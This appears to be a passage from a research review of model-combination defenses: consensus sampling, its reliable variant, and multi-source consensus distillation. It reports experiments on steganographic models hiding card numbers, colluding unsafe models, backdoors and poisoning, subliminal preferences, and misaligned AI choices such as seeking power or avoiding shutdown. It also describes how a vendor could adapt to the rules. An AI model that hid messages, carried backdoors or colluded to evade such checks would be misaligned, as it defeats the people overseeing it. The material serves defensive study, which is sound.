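The developer doesn't have to know which models are safe or which answers belong in U, just as the copyright bound didn't need a definition of "substantially similar". If two of three models plant a security hole once in a billion answers and the third always does, the risk with ten attempts is at most 1 in 100 million.

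### How much an unsafe model can leak

An unsafe model might pass on a secret, such as a user's card number. Kalai and colleagues bound this leakage by comparing the real algorithm with a hypothetical two-step procedure. First, the safe models generate R answers without any input from the unsafe ones. Then a second step, which does depend on the unsafe models, picks one of those answers or abstains. They prove that this procedure can produce exactly the same distribution of outputs as the real algorithm. The unsafe models therefore influence only a choice among R + 1 possibilities, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. This limit is 1 bit when R = 1 and about 3.5 bits when R = 10.

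This limit is tight for a card number but loose for a preference. The model that recommended shoe brand A 80% of the time revealed only 0.28 bits per answer, so even a 1-bit limit can't rule out that preference.

### The abstention rate

Let Z be the sum of low(y) over all possible answers. This is the chance that one attempt returns anything at all. The attempts are independent, so the chance that all R fail is

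P(abstain) = (1 − Z)ᴿ

In an example with three models, two are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. For any answer, only the third model's probability can be lower than both safe models' probabilities, so the second-lowest of the three is at least as high as the lower of the two safe ones. Those lower safe probabilities add up to 0.2 over all answers, and low(y) is at least half of the second-lowest probability. Z is therefore at least 0.1, and the combined model abstains with a probability of at most 0.9ᴿ. The bound is exact if the third model writes only answers that neither safe model would ever write. If the third model is identical to one of the safe ones, Z is 0.6.

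More attempts mean fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee.

| Attempts | Abstains at most | Risk limit if safe models do harm once in a billion answers | Risk limit if they do harm in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 1 in 100 million | 50% |
| 44 | 1% | 1 in 23 million | none |

The last column is based on a remark in Kalai's talk that current models may have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safety training), and that a guarantee of at most ten times that risk isn't very useful.

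No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that never abstains must, in the worst case, make some answer at least 1/Z times as likely as a group of s models does on average. In the example with Z = 0.1, that is ten times as likely.

### Overlap in long answers

The overlap of 0.2 is an assumption, and it may be very optimistic for long texts. If two models punctuate slightly differently, the difference recurs at every comma, and the chance that both would write the same page can shrink exponentially with its length. The two shoe models overlap by 70% on one recommendation but only by about 0.12% on a buying guide with a hundred of them. With s = 1, the combined model would need nearly 600 attempts to have an even chance of producing the guide.

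The same model can have substantially different output distributions when run on different software. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, ran one small Qwen model on vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models whose numerical details differ slightly. At 500 tokens, the total variation distance between the output distributions was 0.586, an overlap of about 0.41. At 2,000 tokens, the overlap was about 0.32. Roughly half of the distance at 500 tokens arose because each program allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. If one program sampled a token outside the other's 20, the whole text had a probability of zero under the other. The result also varied a lot with the prompt and with how the programs grouped requests, so 0.41 isn't a general figure. But separately trained models presumably overlap less than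 two copies of the same model.

The decline may be slower than exponential, because a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. Once the first paragraph uses a punctuation convention, for example, both models may follow it. Overlap is also much less of a problem for short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas or a person's name.

Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap on purpose. Several large models could write short hints for a small model that is too weak to hide a message, and the small model would write the answer. The large models could also check that answer. This might work well against steganography, but it seems less effective against a biased recommendation, since a short hint can easily include "consider brand A".

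Another suggestion is to multiply the acceptance ratio by 2ᴸ, capping the result at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it also multiplies the risk limit by 2ᴸ and lets L more bits leak. Kalai and colleagues argue that this may be tolerable in practice, because an attacker who can't see the safe models will find it hard to exploit the higher limit.

### Hidden messages of 1 to 16 bits

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 bits, with no language model involved. One safe source chose every bit at random, and the other chose a one 52% of the time. The unsafe source also wrote random bits, but it used a secret key to pick certain positions and put a message of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits there. An output counted as unsafe if those positions contained the message, whichever source had written it. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each number of attempts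 from one to five.

Longer messages were suppressed far more strongly, as the theory predicts. The setup is simple enough to calculate approximate rates for five attempts:

| Length of the message | Random safe source | Averaging the three sources | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 67% | 69% |
| 2 bits | 25% | 50% | 43% |
| 4 bits | 6.3% | 38% | 13% |
| 8 bits | 0.4% | 34% | 0.8% |
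| 16 bits | 0.002% | 33% | 0.003% |

Consensus sampling nearly eliminates the 16-bit message, which averaging lets through a third of the time. With a one-bit message, it does slightly worse than averaging. A random string contains the right bit half the time, so the safe sources give such strings substantial probability and the algorithm has no basis for rejecting them. But it rejects many strings with the wrong bit, because the unsafe source never writes them.

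### A one-bit message and a mild preference

A preference between two ordinary options is much like a one-bit message. If two safe models recommend shoe brands A and B equally often and a third model always recommends A, then the message is "A", which the safe models also produce by chance in half of their answers.

The effect of a milder preference is easy to work out for three models with s = 2. Suppose two unaffected models give an answer a probability of e, and a source has raised it to e + d in the third model at the expense of all other answers. For the favored answer, the two lowest probabilities are both e. For the others, they average 1 − e − d/2 in total. Leaving out abstentions, the combined model gives the favored answer

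e / (1 − d/2)

The table compares this with the stricter and looser settings of s, again with one affected model out of three.

| Affected answer | Unaffected models | Affected model | s = 1 (minimum) | s = 2 | s = 3 (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answer | 0.1% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| Brand A | 50% | 80% | 71.4% | 58.8% | 60% |
| An answer that is already usual | 90% | 99% | 98.9% | 94.2% | 93% |

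Assuming two safe models instead of one clearly improves on the minimum rule, because a single model can no longer reduce an alternative's probability to the low value it assigns. But for brand A the result is hardly better than averaging, and for an answer that is already common it is slightly worse.

Abstention doesn't help here either. With one attempt, the combined model recommends A in 50% of conversations and B in 35%, and gives no answer in 15%. The guarantee holds exactly, since the combined model recommends A no more often than an unaffected model would, but the missing answers would all have been recommendations for B.

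The paper also discusses taking the median of the models' probabilities and then rescaling. This works better on the brand question, where the median is 0.5 for both brands, so the preference disappears. Kalai and colleagues use the median only as a preliminary example because nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently when the answers are long texts. With only two brands, a developer can calculate it directly. The median would still fail if two of the three models had the preference.

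A lean does become rare under the safe models in a long enough output, since an unbiased model hardly ever recommends A 71 times in a hundred. If the software treated a guide with a hundred recommendations as one answer, and two of the three models were exactly unbiased, consensus sampling would remove nearly all of the third model's lean, and with four attempts it would abstain only about 6% of the time. But the safe models also have to overlap over the whole guide, including its wording, and they overlap less as the text gets longer. There is also no long answer to check if a hundred users each ask for one recommendation.

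### Hidden numbers in images

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token. Kalai and colleagues wrote 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", and made up a 20-digit card number for each. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third used a published steganography method to hide the number in its image. A decoder recovered the full 67-bit number from all 150 steganographic images, although the images looked normal.

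Averaging the three sources gives the user a steganographic image a third of the time by construction. Consensus sampling with s = 2 did not return one for any of the 30 prompts.

| Attempts | Abstention in the test | Abstention expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The expected figures follow from Z, which is almost exactly ½ here. With only 30 prompts, the observed rates are compatible with these figures, and a true failure rate of up to 12% would be compatible with seeing no failures. In theory the failure rate is much lower, because the ordinary model would almost never draw an image containing the right 67 bits by chance.

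Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it was an easy case. Both safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of one, which made the contrast with the safe sources as large as possible. The method also depends on accurately reported probabilities. To someone without the key, the steganographic images follow practically the same distribution as ordinary ones, so an unsafe model that reported the ordinary probabilities would look just like a safe one. A developer who runs the models can calculate the probabilities directly, but an outside vendor could misreport them.

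### Why misalignment might suit the method

The bound is useful only for harms that safe models almost never cause, and Kalai and colleagues argue that misalignment is such a harm. An aligned model shouldn't plant a security hole or hide a message even once in a billion answers. They add that other techniques offer little reliable protection against these harms, so running several models may be worth the extra computation. Better models alone won't solve the problem, because results in cryptography show that some hidden messages and malicious code cannot be detected by inspection, however intelligent the inspector.

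Consensus sampling discards an answer that only one model could have written, even if it is the best one, because that model could be malicious. Kalai and colleagues defend this with the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. By their account, it seemed the most elegant option at the time but later turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

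The same reasoning covers data poisoning. An attacker has to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models, because otherwise at least s clean models remain and the risk bound still applies. With 20 models and s = 11, the attacker needs ten. The bound holds for every prompt, including one that contains the trigger, whereas Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the prompt on which the models voted.

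A lower s would force the attacker to corrupt more models, but would also make the system easier to shut down. At s = 1, the attacker has to corrupt all 20 models to break the guarantee, yet a single model that assigns zero probability to the others' answers makes the system abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a majority of safe models to limit both risk and abstention.

This argument applies well to some implanted goals, such as sabotaging code for a secret sponsor, which a clean model almost never does. It applies poorly to the loyalty to a construction company described earlier, because an honest model might also give each answer that serves the company. The more a model pursues its goal through ordinary judgment calls, the closer the case is to the one-bit message.

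### Repeated use and harms without a bad answer

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to produce safe models or to verify that s of them are safe. They also note that if every model is unsafe on a given prompt, the combination is too.

The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, so leakage can accumulate over repeated calls, much as in Cohen's bit-by-bit construction. With four attempts per prompt, at most about 2.3 bits can leak per answer. An unsafe model would therefore need at least 29 answers to pass on a 67-bit card number, which is few enough to be a concern in a long conversation.

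A more basic limit, for dispositions, is that the bound applies to a set of unsafe answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that many risks don't take this form, such as social harms that appear as disparities in a distribution. With a political lean, for example, no particular answer is unsafe, and the harm, if any, lies in how often each answer appears. The theorem still applies if every answer that favors one party is called "unsafe", but a neutral model gives such answers half the time. The bound on their probability is then R times one half, which is 1 or more, and so excludes nothing, once R is 2 or more.

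### Reliable Consensus Sampling

A system that often returns nothing is of little use for everyday work. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, first posted in December 2025. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an answer. It runs the same R attempts but keeps the rejected answers and their acceptance ratios. If every attempt fails, it shortlists up to s rejected answers with the highest ratios. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the largest sum.

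The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks quickly as R grows. That is true if Z is around 0.1, but with long answers Z can be so small that the fallback supplies nearly every answer, and the bound is then not very informative.

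In their simulations, Cui and colleagues built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on safety benchmarks, then perturbed those distributions to make the unsafe ones. They averaged the results over different numbers of models and attempts.

| | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe models in the minority* | | |
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
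| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |
| *Unsafe models collude* | | |
| Answer from a safe model | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No answer | 83.0% | 0% |

Abstention disappears, but the share of requests that end with an unsafe model's answer roughly doubles in both settings. Unsafe models' share of the answers users receive falls, however, from 28% to 17% in the first setting, because consensus sampling answers so rarely. Counting answers from unsafe models is a poor fit for the original guarantee, which limits harmful outputs rather than outputs from untrusted models. Consensus sampling may well return a harmless answer from an unsafe model, since the safe models would have written it too.

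The image test gives a better idea of the fallback's risk. With four attempts, all fail on about one prompt in 16, and two thirds of the rejected images are steganographic. The fallback would return a steganographic image unless at least two of the four rejected images were ordinary, because the unsafe source assigns its own image a probability of one, which gives that image the highest final sum. By this calculation, the user would get a hidden card number on nearly 4% of prompts, where consensus sampling would have abstained.

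Abstaining never gave much protection against a mild preference, so less is lost by giving it up, but the fallback doesn't remove the preference either. Cui and colleagues add a feedback step. When someone later finds an answer unsafe, the model that gave it the highest probability is dropped from similar tasks, whether or not that model wrote it. In their simulations, this step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. But it requires a person or program that can recognize a bad answer, and a recommendation for brand A doesn't look bad.

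Abstention is also a problem when the models are harmless but have different habits. In a test by Narang and colleagues, two models had each learned a different opening word, and consensus sampling abstained on every request.

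## Multi-source consensus distillation: the direct test on unwanted traits

Consensus sampling compares whole answers, so it fails completely if two models always open their answers with different words. A rule that compares one token at a time can drop the disputed word and keep the rest of the answer. Narang and colleagues used such rules to remove traits that models had learned from individual sources. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether the copyright method works on dispositions. In July 2026 they combined the models only when answering. In October they added a step that trains one new model on the combined models' answers, and they call the full method Multi-Source Consensus Distillation.

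### Two assumptions and three steps

The developer has to know which source each training example came from. The method also assumes a support margin, meaning that more sources teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behavior. The developer can then choose a number q such that

sources that share any one unwanted behavior < q ≤ sources that teach the skill

and let the combined model adopt only what at least q sources support. Suppose five vendors all teach a skill and no more than two of them share any fault. A q of three, four or five then works. The developer doesn't have to know what the faults are or which vendors have them, but does have to guess how widespread they are.

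The method has three steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each source. These copies are the source models.
2. The developer keeps the sources' prompts but replaces their responses. The source models write the new responses together, one token at a time, under a combination rule.
3. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

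The student never trains on a response from any of the original sources. It is also a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size.

Step 2 can use several rules. The minimum rule is the copyright rule of Vyas and colleagues, applied token by token as in their text experiment. Both this rule and the base-relative minimum require all the source models to agree. The quorum rule is looser and gives each token its q-th highest probability among the source models, then rescales. With four models and q = 3, it uses the third-highest probability, so a single model can't block a token. If q equals the number of models, it is the same as the minimum rule.

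Narang and colleagues compare these rules with three alternatives. Pooled training fine-tunes a single model on all the data. Weight merging averages the changes that fine-tuning made to each source model's weights. Consensus sampling is the method of Kalai and colleagues.

### Planted opening words

In the simplest test, two sources each supplied 1,000 answers to ordinary instructions. Every answer ended with a line that began "Joke:", which represented the wanted skill. One source also began its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", much as a company might insert an advertisement. The base model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

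The minimum rule kept the joke line in 305 of 320 new answers. A student trained on 2,000 of the combined model's answers kept it in 301 (94.1%) and never used either opening word. Pooled training and weight merging kept both the joke line and the opening words.

The opening words resemble memorized passages, since a model trained on the other source would hardly ever begin an answer with "Eagle:". As expected, the copyright method works well on them.

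The minimum rule also worked with eight source models, even though any one of them could have blocked the joke line. It kept the joke line in 117 of 128 answers and let no opening words through. This surprised Narang and colleagues, who looked at the probabilities and found that source models unlikely to continue with a joke usually spread their probability over many tokens instead of putting it all on ending the answer. The joke was therefore still the most likely continuation after rescaling.

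### Hidden preferences for pandas and eagles

A simple search would have found those opening words in the data, so the next test repeated the owl experiment with two teachers, one that preferred pandas and one that preferred eagles. Each source contained one teacher's filtered number sequences and a set of examples with the joke line. The table shows how often the models named each animal when asked for their favorite.

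| | Panda | Eagle | Joke line kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.6% | 19.8% | |
| Base-relative minimum | 4.3% | 21.4% | 88.3% |
| Student | 5.2% | 19.6% | 86.2% |

Narang and colleagues measure the remaining preferences by adding up the increases over the base model and ignoring decreases. That gives 1.56 percentage points for the combined model and 0.55 for the student. Both figures could be due to chance. With about 2,000 answers per animal, two identical models would average about 0.8 points on this measure because it counts only increases. Pooled training and weight merging did not remove the preferences.

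There was also no measurable sign that the combined model's answers carried hidden preferences to the student in step 3. This was a risk because the student starts from the same weights as the source models, and traits tend to pass through unrelated text under that condition.

Different starting weights might make such transfer even less likely. In a small experiment on digit recognition, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) measured how well a student learned digits through a hidden channel. The student's accuracy was 64.3% with one teacher, 34.8% when a second teacher with different starting weights was added, and 19.8% with five such teachers. Different starting weights can't explain the panda and eagle result, because those source models all shared a base. Different base models would also be harder to combine, because models from different families usually divide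 text into different tokens and a token-level rule needs a common vocabulary.

Qwen was a reasonable choice for this test because it picks up subliminal traits easily. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a substantially larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. But we don't know how well the combination rules would work on traits in other model families.

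Another test included other models, but no fine-tuning. Narang and colleagues gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6 different system prompts and treated each prompt as a source. One prompt mentioned a very mild tendency to think of pandas, the other a very mild tendency to think of eagles, and both asked for a joke at the end of general answers. The first four rows of the table show how many percentage points more often the models named a panda or an eagle than a copy with a neutral prompt did.

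| | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Panda prompt | 74.5 | 41.0 |
| Eagle prompt | 64.0 | 33.5 |
| Minimum rule | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Base-relative minimum | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| No answer, minimum rule | 30.5% | 22% |
| No answer, base-relative minimum | 10% | 0.5% |

Both rules kept the joke in at least 95% of completed answers. They sometimes gave no answer because the copies had no available next token in common. This can happen because GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's interface reveals only the five most likely tokens, and Kimi K2.6's provider sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling. The prompts describe the preference as mild because, with stronger wording, the minimum rule failed to answer up to three quarters of the animal questions.

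This test was easier than the one with Qwen because the models almost never named a panda or an eagle under the neutral prompt. The worked calculation showed that the minimum rule removes nearly all of an increase in a very rare answer.

### Bad medical advice alongside a useful skill

In the most realistic test, source models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to classify requests to a digital assistant by their purpose, a practical skill. Each model trained on the same 1,122 classification examples and on answers to the same 7,049 medical questions. These answers were harmful for three models and sound for three. On their own, the models trained on harmful answers gave bad advice in 49% to 58% of their answers, compared with 2.5% to 6% for the models trained on sound ones.

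Narang and colleagues combined four source models, of which one, two or three were harmful. For each combination, a language model judged 80 medical answers, five to each of 16 questions. The table shows how many of the 80 were bad. The figures in parentheses come from a calculation explained below.

| | One harmful model | Two harmful models | Three harmful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17 (13) | 19 (23) | 34 (33) |
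| Weight merging | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 (7) | 13 (7) | 13 (7) |
| Quorum of three | 1 (3) | 13 (7) | 36 (43) |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Student of the base-relative minimum | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The base-relative minimum gave about as little bad advice as the sound models did, even when three of the four source models were harmful. Its students did equally well, with bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 questions, but the advantage over weight merging with three harmful models is too large to be chance. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 19 to 48 percentage points. (With one harmful model, the judge couldn't classify one of the answers, so that combination missed a success criterion that the researchers had set in advance.)

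Every method in the table also kept the skill, raising the share of requests classified correctly from the base model's 66% to between 85% and 88%. The base-relative minimum did slightly worse on a harder part of the task, picking out details such as names and times. It scored 71% to 72%, compared with 75% to 76% for the minimum and quorum rules.

When set to assume only one safe model, consensus sampling returned about 90% of the classifications, which are short and have a fixed format, but only one or two of the 80 medical answers, none of them bad. Narang and colleagues also tried assuming three safe models for the combination with one harmful model. Consensus sampling then returned 78 medical answers, one of them bad, and classified 87% of requests correctly. So a developer who can be confident that three of four sources are safe may not need the new rules, except to avoid running four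 models for every answer.

### Why the minimum rule lets bad advice through

A rough calculation reproduces the main pattern in the table. It treats each medical answer as a single choice between bad and sound advice. On average, the harmful models give bad advice 54% of the time, the sound models 4% and the base model about 1%.

Under the minimum rule, bad advice gets the sound models' 4%, but sound advice gets only the harmful models' 46%. After rescaling, bad advice has a probability of

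0.04 / (0.04 + 0.46) ≈ 8%

whether there are one, two or three harmful models. For the base-relative minimum, the calculation starts from the fact that all the source models give bad advice somewhat more often than the base model. The rule keeps the smallest of these increases, which leaves bad advice at 4%, the same as in a sound model. For pooled training, the calculation simply averages the source models' rates.

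The support margin holds in all three combinations for a rule that requires all four models to agree, because at least one model never learned the harmful advice. But it doesn't fully protect the minimum rule, because it counts only the sources that make a behavior more likely. A single source can also make the alternative less likely, which is how the brand preference got through the minimum rule. With one harmful model, the minimum rule let through three more bad answers than weight merging did, a difference that could easily be chance.

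The quorum of three was the best rule against one harmful model, because a single model could not make bad advice more likely or sound advice less likely. It was the worst method in the table against three harmful models, which could agree on harmful advice and meet the quorum themselves. In that test, 36 of 80 answers gave harmful advice. The quorum rule therefore works only if the developer has correctly guessed the number of bad sources.

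The same pattern appeared in broader misalignment. Narang and colleagues asked each combination 320 questions, most of them about other subjects. The base-relative minimum gave 3 to 5 misaligned answers, compared with 12 to 34 for pooled training and weight merging. Under the quorum rule, the number of misaligned answers rose from 3 with one harmful model to 41 with three harmful models.

The base-relative minimum needs an acceptable base model, and here it had one, which gave bad advice in only one of 80 answers.

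### Five harmful sources out of six

In a separate experiment, harmful sources were an even larger majority. Narang and colleagues split a set of bad medical answers into five shards and added a sixth of the same size with sound answers. About 30% of the 1,762 examples in each shard taught the joke line. The table shows counts out of 320 answers.

| | Bad medical answers | Misaligned answers on other subjects | Joke line in medical answers |
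|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pooled training | 28 | 8 | 280 |
| Weight merging | 43 | 19 | 268 |
| Minimum rule | 22 | 5 | 257 |
| Base-relative minimum | 5 | 2 | 251 |
| Student of the base-relative minimum | 12 | 1 | 203 |
| Consensus sampling | 2 | 0 | 81 |

Consensus sampling gave only 89 medical answers and 97 answers on other subjects, so its low counts mostly reflect requests that it didn't answer.

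The minimum rule gave 22 bad answers, barely fewer than the 28 from pooled training. The base-relative minimum came close to the base model's count, and one sound source out of six was enough. However, the combined model learns a skill only if every source teaches it, as all six did here with the joke line.

The stricter rule also lost more of the wanted behavior in some settings. On 160 general requests, the joke line appeared in 125 answers with the base-relative minimum, 153 with the minimum rule and 154 with pooled training. This is consistent with the stricter rule falling back on the base model, which never added a joke.

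### Where the student differs from the combined model

The student in this experiment gave bad medical advice 12 times, and the combined model that taught it did so five times. The student also kept the joke line in 203 medical answers instead of 251. The rise in bad advice is small enough that chance could explain some of it, but the loss of jokes is clear. Narang and colleagues caution that they didn't use the same model and judge versions in every run, so distillation may not be the only cause. In the classification experiment, students stayed close to their combined models in every comparison.

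On other subjects, the student gave one misaligned answer, down from two. A developer who tested only general questions would have missed this problem and concluded that the student was at least as safe as the combined model. Such tests could also miss the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, which appears only with the right cue.

Research on backdoors supports this concern. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) planted backdoors in teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and trained smaller students on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. Students that learned the planted response did not always give it under the same conditions as their teachers. Gemma teachers, for example, reacted to the trigger anywhere in an instruction, but their students reacted only when it came at the end. Each student had a single teacher, so the results don't carry over directly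 to a combination of teachers. But they are a good reason to test the student itself on the subjects the sources covered, instead of assuming that it behaves like the models that wrote its data.

### Merged weights in earlier work

Weight merging performed poorly in most of these tests, although earlier work had found that it removes unshared traits. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether movie reviews were positive. Each copy also learned an artificial shortcut. In one case, a special token in a review always determined the label, and in another the order of two tokens did. They then averaged the weights:

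merged weights = α₁ × (weights of model 1) + … + αₘ × (weights of model m)

where the α's are positive and sum to one. Averaging six models with six different shortcuts removed the shortcuts almost completely and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. Training one model on all the data removed only a few of them. If two models had learned the same shortcut, averaging preserved it.

Some of the medical results are consistent with this. When one of four models was harmful, merging gave 5 bad answers and pooled training gave 17. When five of six sources were harmful, so that most shared the fault, merging did worse than pooled training.

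In a test with two source models, each with its own opening word, the merged model still used one of them in 105 of 128 answers. This is harder to reconcile with Zaman and colleagues' earlier finding that a shortcut usually disappeared when they gave two models equal weight. One possible reason is that nearly every training answer contained the opening word, so half of the resulting weight change may still have been enough to produce it. Averaging weights also doesn't remove a trait just because the other models lack it. How much of the trait survives depends on how strongly the source model learned it, which a developer can't easily check without knowing what the trait is.

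### Sources that omit the skill or word it differently

Real vendors won't all teach the same thing, so Narang and colleagues tested four sources, each with a different opening word, and removed the joke line from one of them. The minimum rule and the base-relative minimum lost the joke because the model trained on that source never supported it. A quorum of three restored the joke in 104 of 128 answers and still suppressed the opening words. The student kept the joke in 115 answers, more than the combined model that taught it. Pooled training produced an opening word in every answer.

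Two sources can also teach the same thing in different words. In another test, one source ended its answers with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". Each source model gave the other's label almost no probability, so the minimum rule kept a label in only five of 128 answers. Semantic smoothing is a way to recognize such agreement. Before each token, it works as follows:

1. Each source model writes four possible continuations of up to six tokens. The user never sees these.
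2. An embedding model turns every continuation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software compares the vectors across source models.
3. If two continuations are similar enough, each source model adds some probability to the first token of the other's continuation.
4. The combination rule then works on the adjusted probabilities.

With smoothing, the minimum rule kept one of the two labels in 111 of 128 answers and produced no opening words. Three students, trained on about 1,000 of these answers with different random seeds, each kept a label in 110 of 128 answers. The base-relative minimum with smoothing kept a label in only 77 of 128.

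Matching continuations was easy in this test because the software reduced a phrase such as "Joke: why did…" to the single word "joke" before comparing them. Two sound explanations of a medical treatment would be much harder to match, since they might differ in order, detail and emphasis. Smoothing is also slow. One run took more than three hours to generate 128 answers on two graphics processors, or about 90 seconds per answer, although a developer who trains a student model has to do this only once.

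Smoothing could also preserve unwanted dispositions. If two vendors favor the same brand but praise it in different words, an exact rule might discard both phrasings where they differ, while smoothing would count each as support for the other. This helps measure how much the sources really agree, but it makes a disposition that two sources share less likely to disappear by accident. Narang and colleagues also warn that an embedding model can place unrelated phrases close together, and that a source could choose its wording to exploit this.

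### Small models and cooperative sources

All the fine-tuned models in these experiments were Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. Narang and colleagues built the sources themselves and made them far more alike than real vendors' data would be. The answers with opening words all came from one model, and two of those datasets shared 681 of their 1,000 prompts. In the classification experiment, the three harmful source models trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, as did the three sound ones. This similarity made agreement on the useful skill much easier than it would be among datasets from different companies. It also meant that the sound models hardly ever disagreed about medicine, which probably helped the rules recognize sound advice.

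The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know how well the rules would work on models trained by reinforcement learning or on human preferences. We also learn little about mild preferences. The harmful models gave bad advice in about half of their answers, against 1% for the base model, and no test gave one source a slight preference between two common answers, as in the running-shoe example. By the earlier arithmetic, the base-relative minimum would remove such a preference unless all the other source models happened to drift the same way.

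No independent team seems to have published a replication yet. In the one published response, mentioned earlier, Egan and colleagues objected to the July version because the individual models still learn the trait. The October version partly answers this objection, because users get a student that never trained on the affected responses, but the developer still shouldn't release the source models.

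None of the sources in these tests adapted to the combination rule, and a malicious vendor who knew the rule might do better by attacking the skill. Under the minimum rule, one vendor can make a useful token very unlikely in its own source model, which limits that token's score however likely the other models make it. Under the base-relative minimum, the vendor could undo what the other sources had taught for that token but couldn't push it below its base probability. A quorum of all but one would ignore a single such vendor.

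A vendor could also sell data under several names. If one company supplies three of four sources, a quorum of three will pass on whatever that company's data teaches. Requiring unanimity still works if at least one source is truly separate and doesn't have the same fault. Narang and colleagues point out that preventing this requires reliable records of where the data came from, because a combination rule treats real agreement and agreement arranged by one actor the same way.

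## Dispositions that every shard shares

The combination rules can remove an unwanted trait only if at least one model lacks it. If every model recommends shoe brand A 80% of the time and brand B otherwise, the minimum rule, the geometric rule and averaging all give A 80%. So does the base-relative minimum, even if the base model was neutral. Small differences between the models can make the preference stronger. If three models recommend A 75%, 80% and 85% of the time, the lowest probabilities are 75% for A and 15% for B, which the minimum rule rescales to 83% for A and 17% for B.

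### What pretraining puts into every shard

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text that comes mostly from the web. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion of AI in this text affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text. Another got text filtered with a blocklist that removed most discussion of AI, discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

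Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered an aligned action and a misaligned one that would, for example, help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios in the documents | Other scenarios |
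|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although the harm from such documents did last in some versions that got them only near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained each version once and used a simple test, a choice between two written options, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But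 a gap of 25 percentage points after identical post-training is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sharding would not have isolated this influence. Nearly a tenth of the text touched on the theme, and it came from unconnected novelists, journalists and researchers. Every shard would have contained a lot of it, whether a developer divided the data at random, by author or by website. Even keeping the theme out of one of two shards would help only a little. If one model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the other 31%, the minimum rule would choose it 36% of the time. The base-relative minimum isn't available at this stage, because separately pretrained models have no base model to fall back on.

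### How alike separately trained models are

The closest thing to a direct test of sharded pretraining comes from image models. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes two models trained on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With 100,000 photographs each, the models generated nearly identical new faces from the same random noise, with occasional exceptions. Models trained on too few images memorize them instead. So two models that share no training examples can still behave almost identically if each is trained on enough data from the same distribution.

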